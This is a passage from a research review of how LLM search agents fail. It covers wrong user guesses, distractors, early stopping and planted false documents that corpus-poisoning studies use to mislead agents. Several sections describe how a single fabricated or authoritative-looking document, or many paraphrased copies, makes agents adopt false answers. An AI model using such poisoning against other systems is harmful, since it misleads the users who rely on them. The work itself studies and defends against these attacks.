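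In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks. They paused runs by a small model, Qwen3-8B, and inserted either failed actions with their error messages or neutral turns of the same length. The state of the house and the number of remaining actions stayed the same. Three failed turns lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points, compared with 5.6 to 5.9 for three neutral turns. Across all conditions, failed turns lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral turns.

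In this game, length often did more damage than failure, the opposite of the Qwen3-Next result. The two experiments used different tasks and measured different outcomes (finishing a task and changing a search strategy), so the proportions need not match.

The household experiment also shows that uncontrolled records can be misleading. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when the history contained no errors and 6.7% of the time when errors made up at least 40% of it. This 33-point gap is far larger than the effect of inserting failures, probably because hard tasks cause both errors and failure.

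Deleting the most recent failed turn raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the last two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0. These gains come from different sets of runs, so deleting the second turn doesn't necessarily help more than deleting the first. Deletion also shortens the context, which helps by itself.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that small models tend to repeat a call that has just failed. It attributes this to the exact text of the failed call, which stays in the context and makes the same call more likely.

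### A wrong guess from the user

An agent's first guess can be wrong, like Uttarakhand in the Idaho example. Xiao and Yu studied such guesses under controlled conditions by putting the guess in the question. In one question, the user asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, and the right answer is Dagny Vantiel. In the wrong-guess condition, the user adds that they believe it was Maren Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check.

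These worlds contain three documents for each candidate. The agent has a good reason to prefer the right answer, because the documents supporting it are firsthand records from the time, while those supporting the wrong answer are later attributions.

The wrong guess lowered accuracy by 15.2 to 43.5 percentage points in six models. It had no detected effect on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and Xiao and Yu excluded Fable 5 because it returned too many empty responses. An agent can fail here because it never finds the evidence against the guess, because it sees that evidence in the results but doesn't open it, or because it opens it and still gives the wrong answer. Three models illustrate these failures. Each cell gives the percentage without a guess, then with the wrong guess:

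| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-Next | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence in search results | 76 → 21 | 76 → 66 | 76 → 75 |
| Counter-evidence opened | 76 → 21 | 58 → 26 | 76 → 74 |
| Wrong candidate chosen after opening it | 19 → 12 | 2 → 6 | 1 → 25 |
| Loss of accuracy (points) | 43.5 | 34.0 | 21.2 |

Luna had trouble finding counter-evidence. The share of its queries that contained the guessed name rose from 14% to 79%, and most of its searches then returned mainly documents supporting the guess. Whenever it came across counter-evidence, it opened the document and usually answered correctly. However, the search tool matches keywords, so a query containing "Maren Corvane" tends to return documents about her even if the agent is trying to check the claim. An embedding retriever might have returned more documents on both sides.

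Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but often didn't open it. GLM-5 found and opened it about as often as before, but chose the wrong candidate in 25% of those runs, up from 1%. An evaluation that checks only whether the right document reached the context would miss GLM-5's problem.

The agents may have been deferring to the user more than protecting a belief. A correct guess from the user raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points. When Xiao and Yu asked the agent to state its own hypothesis before searching, the change in accuracy ranged from −6.0 to 9.5 points, and only GLM-5 showed a detectable improvement. Such a hypothesis also differs from the guess about Uttarakhand, which the agent formed partway through a search.

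Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRewind*, varied the starting belief in a more realistic setting. They ran Open Deep Research with GPT-4o on two sets of research tasks, starting the agent from either the most or the least plausible of five competing beliefs. On one set, its reports included 17.5% of the expected findings after the most plausible start and 12.9% after the least plausible one. The share of accepted claims that the agent's own later evidence contradicted was also higher after the least plausible start, at 46.4% compared with 24.0%. A poor start therefore made the final reports worse, even though the agent later found evidence against many of the claims it had accepted.

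### Instructions and separate searches

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent to look at the other side. Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six models that had received the wrong guess. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with no added instruction:

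| Model | Search against hypothesis: opened | Search against hypothesis: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

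For Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next, accuracy and the share of runs in which the agent opened counter-evidence rose by about the same amount. The instruction to search against the hypothesis worked better, perhaps because the other instruction covers only candidates the agent has already seen.

With the instruction, GLM-5 gained 30.1 points, more than it had lost from the wrong guess. It opened hardly any more counter-evidence, so the instruction must have changed what it did with evidence it was already reading. Without the instruction, GLM-5 had made no choice in 22% of the runs, so some of the gain probably came from committing to an answer.

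When instructed to search against its hypothesis, MiniMax opened counter-evidence more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. One possible reason is that the instruction applies to whichever answer the agent currently favors, so an agent that has already moved to the right candidate then looks for evidence against it. This explanation fits less well with the finding that reading both sides also lowered accuracy. Xiao and Yu treat these tests as exploratory, and the tests don't establish which instruction suits which model.

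A more thorough remedy is to keep competing hypotheses in separate contexts. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to five hypotheses and search for evidence on each independently. A final step compared summaries of what each search found. On a small subset of BrowseComp, this raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy from 46.7% with a single search to 60.0%.

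Most of that gain came from searching several times. Running five ordinary searches and keeping the answer the model was most confident in scored 58.3%. The scores on this subset suggest it had 60 questions, so the two methods would differ by only one question. The hypothesis method also led by 1.4 to 4.4 points on three other sets of questions and used about 29% fewer tool calls than five full searches.

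## One false document in the search results

In the small worlds that Xiao and Yu built, several documents support the wrong candidate. On the web, a search agent can also find a single page that states a wrong answer outright, while the rest of the evidence supports the right one. Several research teams have recreated this situation by adding one false document to a large collection and leaving the true documents in place.

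### Two routes to the truth

In *DRNoise*, Nie, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks in which no single true document states the answer. The agent has to work it out from records such as ledgers, rosters and delivery logs. Each task has two separate sets of records, which the paper calls routes, and either is enough to derive the answer.

One task asks for the supplier whose safety certificate was valid on 31 March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on schedule. Two routes lead to the answer, Brindle Components. The first uses a vendor directory that gives each supplier a code, along with records of certificate expiry dates and of scheduled and actual arrival times. The second uses payment account codes and a log of arrivals at the gate. In the "noisy" version of the task, the collection also contains a short review from a trade publication that contradicts the records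 by naming Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions.

Refuting the review takes less evidence than finding the right answer. One late shipment or an expired certificate rules out Orison. To show that Brindle is the answer, the agent needs Brindle's certificate, the arrival times of all three shipments and a reason to exclude every other supplier.

The 1,650 true records are mixed in with the BrowseComp-Plus documents. The agent may search up to 100 times, and each search returns five snippets. The two versions of a task differ by one document, so the experiment measures the full effect of adding it, including changes in search rankings and in the agent's later queries.

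### Conditional deference

A fall in accuracy doesn't reveal whether the agent adopted the false answer or made some other mistake. Nie and colleagues therefore also report conditional deference. Let $C$ be the tasks an agent solves without the false summary, and $D$ the tasks for which it gives the summary's answer once the summary is there. Then

$$\text{conditional deference} = \frac{|C \cap D|}{|C|}$$

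This is the share of previously solved tasks that switch to the planted answer. All figures in the table are percentages, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Accuracy without false summary | Accuracy with it | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
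| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

One false document lowered the accuracy of the four stronger models by 66 to 88 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost only 7 points, but its accuracy was already low without the document. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell from 70% to 22% in a different agent framework, MiroFlow, so the software around the model can't be the only cause.

The follow-up tests use a single run of GPT-5.4, which solved 81 tasks without the false summary and 12 with it. It switched to the false answer on 68 of those 81 tasks, a conditional deference of 84.0%. It also gave the false answer on all 19 tasks it had failed without the summary. On the ten yes/no tasks, any wrong answer counts as deference, which could inflate the figure. Without those tasks, conditional deference is still at least 87%.

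### Shorter searches

In all 100 noisy runs, GPT-5.4 retrieved both the false summary and at least one true record. But its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs that retrieved a complete route fell from 45% to 16%.

The agent probably retrieves a few records that don't settle the question, sees a document that appears to, and stops. In one run that Nie and colleagues examined, the agent had to find a code name. It ran two searches, and both returned the false summary and the same four records, which neither contradicted nor confirmed the summary. The agent gave the false answer, although it had found the right one in four searches when the summary was absent.

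Stopping early doesn't explain every failure. Ten of the 68 tasks that switched to the false answer had a complete route in the context. Only 16 noisy runs had a complete route, so at least 10 of those 16 ended with the false answer. In another supplier task, the agent had retrieved enough by its seventh search to identify the right supplier. It had also seen that a shipment from the supplier named in the false document was due at 11:30 and arrived at 12:06. That record came up again in the ninth search, but the agent still named the wrong supplier. Nie and colleagues chose the supplier runs as illustrations, so these runs don't show how common each failure is.

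An earlier experiment found a similar loss of accuracy, but the agent did not search less. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four fictional webs with over 15,000 articles and put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, while its average number of tool calls went from 6.45 to 6.61. An agent can evidently keep searching and still fail to use what it finds. The questions were answerable, since a small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

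### The same records without a search

Nie and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 all the true records for each task, so it didn't have to search. It solved all 100 tasks with these records alone and 91 when they added the false summary, compared with 12 when it had to search. Since it failed only nine tasks, it must have solved at least 59 of the 68 on which it had switched to the false answer during search. GPT-5.4 can therefore usually reject the false summary when it has all the true records.

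The 9-point loss is about as large as the loss Amiraz and colleagues measured from one hard distractor in their fixed-document tests. A fixed-document test of these tasks would have shown an ordinary distractor effect and left most of the problem undetected.

The gap between 91 and 12 can't be attributed to stopping early alone, because a model that receives everything at once also has both complete routes and no earlier queries or half-formed conclusions in its context. When Nie and colleagues replaced one route with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4 solved 63 tasks while searching. Much of the false summary's advantage therefore came from stating its answer directly when the true answer had to be pieced together. Even with the direct report, the model switched to the false answer on 29 of the 81 tasks it had previously solved.

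### A model of stopping too soon

The paper includes a mathematical model of this failure. Suppose an agent has seen the false claim but nothing that refutes it. Let $r$ be the probability that it finds a refutation before it stops. Let $\delta_0$ be the probability that it gives the false answer if it finds no refutation, and $\delta_1$ the probability that it does so even after finding one. The overall probability of the false answer is

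$$d = (1 - r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1$$

Verification can therefore fail in two places, when the agent acquires the refutation and when it uses it.

A refutation may take several steps. In the supplier task, the agent might have to find Orison's code, then the shipments under that code, and then their arrival times. Say there are $m$ such stages, and that before completing each one the agent stops with probability $s$ and gives the false answer. To isolate the effect of stopping, assume that every search completes a stage and that the agent always answers correctly once it has the refutation. It gets there only if it continues $m$ times in a row, so

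$$d = 1 - (1 - s)^m$$

If the agent has a 10% chance of stopping at each of five stages, $d = 1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$. It then gives the false answer 41% of the time, even though it always answers correctly once it has the refutation. Without the false summary, the same agent can score 100%, because it has no early answer to stop at. A larger search budget doesn't help, since the agent chooses to end the search.

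Real searches often turn up nothing new. If each search completes a stage with probability $p$ and the budget is unlimited, the probability of reaching the refutation is

$$r = \left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s + (1-s)\,p}\right)^m$$

With $p = 0.5$ and the same values of $s$ and $m$, $r$ is about 0.37, so the agent gives the false answer 63% of the time. These figures are for the worst case, in which the agent always repeats the false claim when it stops early.

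Nie and colleagues did not estimate $s$, $p$ or $m$ from their runs, so the model proves what can happen but doesn't measure how much of the observed loss comes from stopping. For GPT-5.4, $\delta_1$ was clearly above zero, because some runs ended with the false answer after a refutation arrived.

### False conclusions in research reports

The *DRNoise* tasks have short answers, but people often use search agents to write long reports. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) prepared one false conclusion for each of 100 report-writing tasks. They checked by hand that each conclusion was false, then generated documents that supported it. For example, the false conclusion for a question about modelling catalysts is that a chemistry program has a built-in feature that solves the problem.

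The study tested two open frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. A report counted as a failure only if it presented the false conclusion as its own. This happened in 54.7% of reports on average when the search results included one false document, and never when they included none.

The models that ran the agents could recognise these documents as false when they had to check them one at a time. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, all judged it false. Agents that adopted the documents' conclusions were therefore able to reject them but did not do so during the research.

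Agents never adopted the false conclusion in their reports without first retrieving a false document, so the adoption rate is the share of tasks in which an agent retrieved one, multiplied by the share of those tasks in which it accepted the conclusion. An agent can therefore look more resistant to false evidence simply because it found less of it. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow retrieved a false document in 94% of tasks and accepted the conclusion in 80.9% of those, which gives an adoption rate of 76%. WebThinker accepted it almost as often (76.4%) but retrieved a false document in only 72% of tasks, so its adoption rate was 55%.

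### Authority and style

Zhu and colleagues varied the apparent publisher of the false documents and, separately, their style. They also tested Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent. The table shows the percentage of reports that adopted the false conclusion, with up to three false documents available:

| False documents | Open frameworks | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High authority, paper style | 61.0 | 54 |
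| Medium authority, paper style | 57.7 | 46 |
| Low authority, paper style | 46.2 | 8 |
| High authority, blog style | 53.0 | 41 |
| High authority, news style | 44.0 | 34 |
| High authority, social post style | 37.5 | 28 |

The authority comparison mostly isolates the effect of authority, because the instructions for generating the documents changed the publisher and web address but not the quality of the writing. The style comparison varied length as well as style, with targets of 1,200 to 2,000 words for the paper-style documents and 120 to 300 for the posts. The papers may have been more persuasive partly because they contained more supporting detail.

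Gemini almost entirely ignored low-authority sources, but the open frameworks adopted those sources' conclusions in nearly half of the reports. These results aren't strictly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter Gemini's web search and supplied the documents as local files instead. An agent may treat a file from its user differently from a page it found itself.

In *DRNoise*, presenting the false claim as an anonymous forum post reduced GPT-5.4's conditional deference from 84.0% to 54.3%. Presenting it as an official audit report made almost no difference (82.7%), perhaps because the trade review was already convincing enough. The forum post was also cautiously worded, which may explain part of the drop.

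*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found the same general preference in a test with fixed documents. It gave 13 open models two conflicting tables of fictional facts, each attributed to a different source. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

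Visible signs that a source is untrustworthy don't reliably protect an agent from being misled. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search tool with one that generates a document for every query, and controlled how trustworthy the source looked. Several agents built on open models answered confidently even when the sources had obvious credibility problems.

### When the false document arrives

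Timing had a larger effect than authority or style in the open frameworks. The adoption rate was 40.5% when the false documents appeared in the first search results and 44.2% when they could appear in later searches. It rose to 85.5% when Zhu and colleagues added the documents to the end of the last search results the agent received before writing its report.

An agent that sees a false claim early may still find evidence against it, or may drop the claim while summarising its notes. An agent that first sees the claim at the end has no searches left to check it. Late documents are also closest to the report in the context, so the same result could occur if the agent gives more weight to recent text. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The middle condition is harder to interpret because false documents appeared only if they were relevant to a query, so some runs may never have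 retrieved one.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, found a weaker trend with true documents that answer a slightly different question. For example, an agent looking for the official winner of Best Picture might find a page about the film the presenters first announced by mistake. Tongyi DeepResearch adopted the answer from such a document in 9% of runs when it arrived early, 10% in the middle and 15% late. With 100 runs per condition, these differences could easily be due to chance.

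### Why did search rank matter so little?

Zhu and colleagues also varied the position of the false documents in a list of search results. The adoption rate was 66.2% when the documents were at the front, 65.5% in their natural positions and 64.5% at the back. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, by contrast, swapping the first two results changed the rate of wrong answers by up to 66 percentage points.

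The search budget may explain part of this difference. Xiao and Yu's agents had only three tool calls and very short snippets, so the order of the results could determine what they read before they had to answer. The agents in the report experiment had no such tight limit, and the preview of each false document already stated or implied the false conclusion, so even a document at the bottom of the list could mislead an agent before it opened anything.

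The competing evidence was different too. In Xiao and Yu's worlds, the two swapped documents name rival candidates equally directly, so whichever comes first gains an advantage. Many of the false conclusions in the report tasks concern a method or result that doesn't exist. Real web pages seldom deny the existence of something nobody has heard of, so the false document may have had no direct rival in the list.

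Both explanations are plausible, and neither team tested them. Giving Xiao and Yu's agents a larger budget would test the first, and giving the report tasks a page that directly contradicts the false conclusion would test the second. Shah and Ozgur's results don't help here, because they placed their false article only at the top. The finding about rank also concerns positions within one page of ten results, and a false document on a page the agent never requests can't mislead it.

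### One copy or many

Adding more false documents made little difference in the open frameworks. The adoption rate was 54.7% with one, peaked at 61.0% with three and was 58.3% with five. The number mattered more for Gemini, whose adoption rate rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three and then levelled off.

Copies had a larger effect in *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026), which also measured conditional deference. One false passage overturned 29% to 48% of the answers that four agents based on small open models had got right, and eight paraphrased copies overturned 58% to 66%. These agents saw three passages per search and could search at most four times, so eight copies could make up most of the passages they saw.

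For three agents, Yang and colleagues recorded whether the passage with the true answer ever reached the context. As the number of copies rose from one to eight, the share of runs that retrieved this passage fell from 53–72% to 20–31%. In runs that did retrieve it, eight copies misled the agent about as often as one. The copies seem to work mainly by keeping the true passage out of the context, although the questions on which an agent still finds it may be easier. In the report experiment, each search returned ten results, and there may have been no single decisive page to displace.

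Copies of the true answer shortened the search just as much as copies of the false one. The agent Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches without copies and about 1.9 with eight copies of either kind. This supports the idea that agents stop searching when they see a passage that states an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

### Telling agents to check

Nie and colleagues added three different instructions to GPT-5.4's prompt. The table shows the results with the false summary present:

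| Added instruction | Tasks solved (of 100) | Conditional deference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0 |
| Check that the retrieved documents support the answer, and keep searching | 28 | 69.1 |
| Do not rely on summaries that state an answer; check them against the records | 67 | 19.8 |
| Cite at least two record-level documents before answering | 64 | 21.0 |

Of the three instructions, only the general one to check is a fair test of a defence. Nie and colleagues knew about the trap when they wrote the other two, and in both they told the agent to believe the records when a summary conflicts with them. That rule is right for these tasks, but on the web a summary may correct an error in the raw records. Still, the large gains show that GPT-5.4 could find and use the evidence while searching.

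General instructions had a similarly limited effect on DeerFlow. When Zhu and colleagues told the agent to treat information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it, the adoption rate fell from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered the rate to 20–58% on its own. Using both worked best for two models, but with Intern-S1-Pro the rate was 62%, slightly higher than with either alone. The checking agent searched the same collection, so it could retrieve the false documents again and accept them.

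Yang and colleagues changed the agent's training instead. They trained a small model on example searches that continue past the false copies to the original source, then used reinforcement learning that penalised wrong answers and rewarded finding the source. With eight false copies, conditional deference fell to 28.9%, compared with 59% to 73% for seven existing agents. Accuracy with eight copies was still only 16.7%, because the trained agent found the original source in 26% of runs.

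## What recorded searches show

Planting a false document or swapping two search results can show what that change does, but not how often ordinary searches fail in the same way. Researchers study that by recording agents' searches and looking for patterns in them. But agents decide what to search for and when to stop, so runs that differ in one respect usually differ in others too, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one difference.

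### Six agents on the same questions

Liu and Zhu gave all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions to six agents, which used the same software, search tool and retriever. (The Idaho question comes from these runs.) The last two columns of the table are medians per question.

| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Gold documents found (%) | Searches | Final context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0 | 52.0 | 33 | 86,000 |
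| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2 | 64.2 | 30 | 84,000 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2 | 63.0 | 19 | 66,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6 | 75.4 | 21 | 72,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2 | 78.2 | 22 | 68,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 14 | 52,000 |

Of the six agents, the most accurate searched the least and the least accurate searched the most. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with retrieval recall, measured here as the average share of the labelled evidence documents that an agent had found by its 25th search, but only 0.16 with the average size of the final context.

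Each correlation uses six data points, one per agent. Liu and Zhu resampled the questions and got an interval of 0.96 to 1.00 for recall, but this only shows how stable the figure is for these six agents. If the agents were a random sample of all agents, the 95% interval would be about 0.91 to 1.00 for recall and −0.75 to 0.86 for context size. The link with recall is therefore probably real, but we can learn almost nothing from the figure for context size, which also depends on the choice of average. The correlation is −0.81 with the median context sizes in the table instead of the means.

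### Never found, or found and not used

Liu and Zhu sort all failed runs, including those that end without an answer, into retrieval gaps, where the agent found no gold document, and utilization gaps, where it found at least one. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of failures for five agents and 48.0% for Kimi K2.6. All six agents used the same retriever, so the differences in how much gold evidence they found must come from their queries. In most retrieval gaps, the agent also found no document that supported any of the clues.

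A utilization gap doesn't always mean that the agent misread its evidence. Finding one gold document is enough for the label, and in 43.2% of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps the agent had found only some of the gold documents. A gold document may also be no use to an agent that hasn't solved the other clues. For example, an author's list of publications only helps an agent that already knows she is the right author.

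The agent may also have seen only a snippet of the document. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) classifies this separately, as a selection failure. In one run, three of the four gold pages appeared in the search results, but the agent opened none of them and answered with the Faisal Mosque instead of the Taj-ul-Masajid.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) put a page containing the decisive passage at the top of the agent's first search results, with its usual title and a short preview. On about 25 questions per model, Nemotron opened a page with the decisive passage in only 38% of runs and Qwen3.5 in 40%. Compared with ordinary search, accuracy rose by 10 points for Nemotron, which could be chance, and by 22 for Qwen3.5. Putting the passage directly into the context raised accuracy by 26 points for Nemotron and 57 for Qwen3.5, even though Nemotron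 often kept searching and never answered. Many failures that look like poor use of evidence may therefore occur because the agent never opened the page containing it.

In *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), four expert annotators marked the earliest decisive mistake in 1,243 failed runs by eight agents. They attributed only 22.8% of the failures to a gap in what the agent had searched for. The most common cause, at 27.2%, was mishandling candidate answers, for example by settling on one too early.

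Much of this disagreement comes from the labels. If an agent settles on Uttarakhand and never finds a page about Idaho, the failure counts as a retrieval gap under the first method, but an annotator would probably blame the early choice. In the runs that Liang and colleagues studied, the retrieved text contained the correct answer word for word only 25.0% of the time, so missing evidence was probably common there too. They also kept only failures that an annotator could explain from the record alone, which may exclude many runs where the agent had no sign of what it was missing.

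The share of failures from each cause also depends on the questions. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, Zhou and colleagues traced only about 6% of failures to a wrong search direction.

### Early evidence and long tails

To see when agents found evidence, Liu and Zhu divided each run into episodes. An episode was one search plus any pages the agent opened before the next search. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes added no new evidence document. The last episode that did add one came early, with medians ranging from the third episode to the ninth across agents. GLM 5.1 typically continued for one episode after that, and gpt-oss-120b for 19.

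After five episodes, Tongyi DeepResearch had retrieved a gold document in 28.8% of its runs and GLM 5.1 in 51.9%. By episode 25, every agent was within 10 percentage points of its final rate, and the final rates ranged from 59.6% to 86.0%. Failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, and most of the extra length came after the agent last found new evidence.

These figures might be a reason for agents to stop sooner. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 episodes would preserve 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers. This is an upper bound because it assumes that an agent cut off after finding a gold document would still give the same answer.

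An episode without new evidence can still be useful. In the Idaho question, the pages that helped Kimi K2.6 rule out Texas or Arizona probably don't count as evidence, but the agent needed them to reach the answer.

The fact that agents find evidence early also doesn't prove that late searches are useless. An agent that finds what it needs quickly usually stops quickly, so the runs still going after 25 searches are mostly on questions that are hard for that agent. It would probably find less on those questions at any stage.

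### The same question, with and without the evidence

On 366 questions, some of the six agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. Agents that retrieved one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the rest. Because this compares agents on the same questions, the link between recall and accuracy isn't only due to some questions being easier both to find evidence for and to answer.

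The comparison still doesn't prove that finding the document produced the right answer, because a stronger agent may be better at both searching and reasoning. In a statistical model of the same runs, differences in recall accounted for 56% to 60% of the stronger agents' lead over gpt-oss-120b, so other abilities may explain much of the rest. The cause can also run the other way, because an agent that has already guessed the answer can search for it by name and retrieve the gold document. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that they can't separate skill at writing queries from prior knowledge.

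They also ran four of the agents on 200 BrowseComp questions on the open web. Nobody has labelled the relevant pages there, so a language model judged whether the agent had gathered enough facts to answer each question. Accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the share of questions for which the facts were judged sufficient, and at 0.12 with the number of tool calls. This agrees with the main result, but the correlations rest on four data points, even fewer than the earlier six, and a model's judgment of sufficiency is less reliable than a list of labelled documents.

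Pagadala and colleagues tested more directly whether increasing recall improves accuracy. They had each search return 20 results instead of five, in runs that began with a wrong guess in the conversation. The share of gold documents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5, with a 95% interval of −5.0 to 6.0, which is too wide to rule out a useful gain. Still, a correlation of 0.99 across agents doesn't guarantee that a given method of finding more documents will help. Returning more results also adds distractors, and an agent that finds more documents through better queries may be better in other ways too.

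Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, tried to improve the agent's queries. In one of their examples, the question is who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but an agent may fix on William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper, and spend its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. To prevent this, their software keeps a checklist of unanswered sub-questions and directs each search at one of them. The retriever is unchanged, so the agent could have found the same passages before with better queries.

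On 1,000 questions that require several documents, wrong answers with missing evidence fell from 383 to 274, but total wrong answers fell only from 577 to 572. With a second retriever, wrong answers with missing evidence fell from 382 to 234, and the total again fell much less. Wei and colleagues conclude that the main problem had shifted from finding evidence to judging whether it is sufficient.

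The way failures were labeled may have produced much of this shift. If the agent with a checklist ticks off a sub-question before finding its evidence, the failure counts as a reasoning error. The agent without a checklist can't make that mistake, so the same failure usually counts as missing evidence. Every explicit refusal to answer also has its own category, whatever evidence was missing. With the first retriever, reasoning errors and refusals rose by about 100 in total, nearly as much as missing-evidence failures fell.

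### Why long runs and wrong answers go together

Many researchers find that failed runs are longer. On one set of questions in *VGR-Searcher* (2026), which tests an agent that searches with images as well as text, correct runs averaged 50.7 turns and incorrect ones 87.2. The pattern is weaker in *LongSearchEval* (2026), where none of 11 measures of search activity had a correlation above 0.14 with the outcome scores across 1,600 runs by 16 models.

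One explanation is that a growing context makes the agent worse at using evidence it already has. Figures in *TAEC* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seem to confirm this. The agents in the paper search page images from reports and slides. In one test, an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash kept every retrieved page in its context. These figures cover only the questions for which the gold page was among the first five pages retrieved.

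| Searches in the run | Questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 602 | 96.0 |
| 2 | 117 | 91.5 |
| 3 | 37 | 83.8 |
| 4–5 | 24 | 91.7 |
| 6–8 | 33 | 48.5 |
| 9 or more | 51 | 39.2 |

Accuracy was 56.8 points lower after nine or more searches than after one, even though the evidence was present from the first search in every row. However, the agent chose how long to search, and it presumably continued when it was unsure. A confusing question or a hard-to-read page can cause both more searches and a wrong answer.

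Let $\ell$ be the length of a run and $d$ the difficulty of its question. The accuracy at each length is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \ell) = \sum_d P(\text{correct} \mid d, \ell)\, P(d \mid \ell)$$

The first factor is how well the agent does on questions of a given difficulty, and the second is how common those questions are among runs of that length. Accuracy can fall with length because either one changes. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions, in which the agent gets 95% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, no matter how long it searches:

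| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 760 | 20 | 93 |
| Many searches | 40 | 180 | 42 |

Accuracy drops by 51 points although searching longer does no harm at all.

Other figures in *TAEC* allow a rough check on how much of the searching agent's decline in accuracy comes from harder questions. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that retrieves pages once and answers immediately. It builds up no history, so any decline in its accuracy across the same groups of questions must come from the questions. It got 86.7% right on questions where the searching agent had stopped after one search, and 48.4% on those where the agent had searched at least six times. The searching agent's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 37.9% across the same groups. Question difficulty could therefore account for about 38 points of the agent's 56-point decline.

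These groups include questions for which the first search missed the gold page. A second comparison, with a smaller model, covers only questions for which a single retrieval found that page. The search agent's accuracy was 16.5 points lower on the questions with its longest runs than on those with its shortest, and the single-retrieval system's accuracy was 10.7 points lower on the same questions. In both comparisons, therefore, about two-thirds of the decline occurs even without a long history.

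The remaining third isn't necessarily due to the context. If an agent happens to misread a page, its run may become both long and wrong, while another system reading the same page afresh is unaffected. Grouping questions by how many searches the agent made therefore puts such runs in the groups with many searches.

Wu and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they fixed the retrieved pages, kept the gold page in the context and added text from unrelated documents. Accuracy fell from 78.8% to 74.8% with 16,000 extra tokens and to 73.6% with 32,000. The 5.2-point loss at 32,000 tokens is close to what strong models lose in tests with filler text and no searching.

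The two tests used different agents, so the difference between 56.8 and 5.2 does not measure the effect of difficulty. The first agent kept every page image, while the second rebuilt its context at each step from summaries and a few selected images. Unrelated text is also probably less harmful than what builds up in a real search, such as pages that almost answer the question and the agent's own mistaken conclusions.

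An agent's own mistakes can do more harm. Pagadala and colleagues collected wrong answers that four models had given without any evidence. They then presented each answer to the model as its own earlier statement, along with passages containing the correct answer. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, while the other three models lost 2 points or less. Long reasoning may also do some harm, even when it is correct. *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) varied how much a model reasoned before a single search, and answers became less accurate as the reasoning grew longer.

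### Deleting one document and searching again

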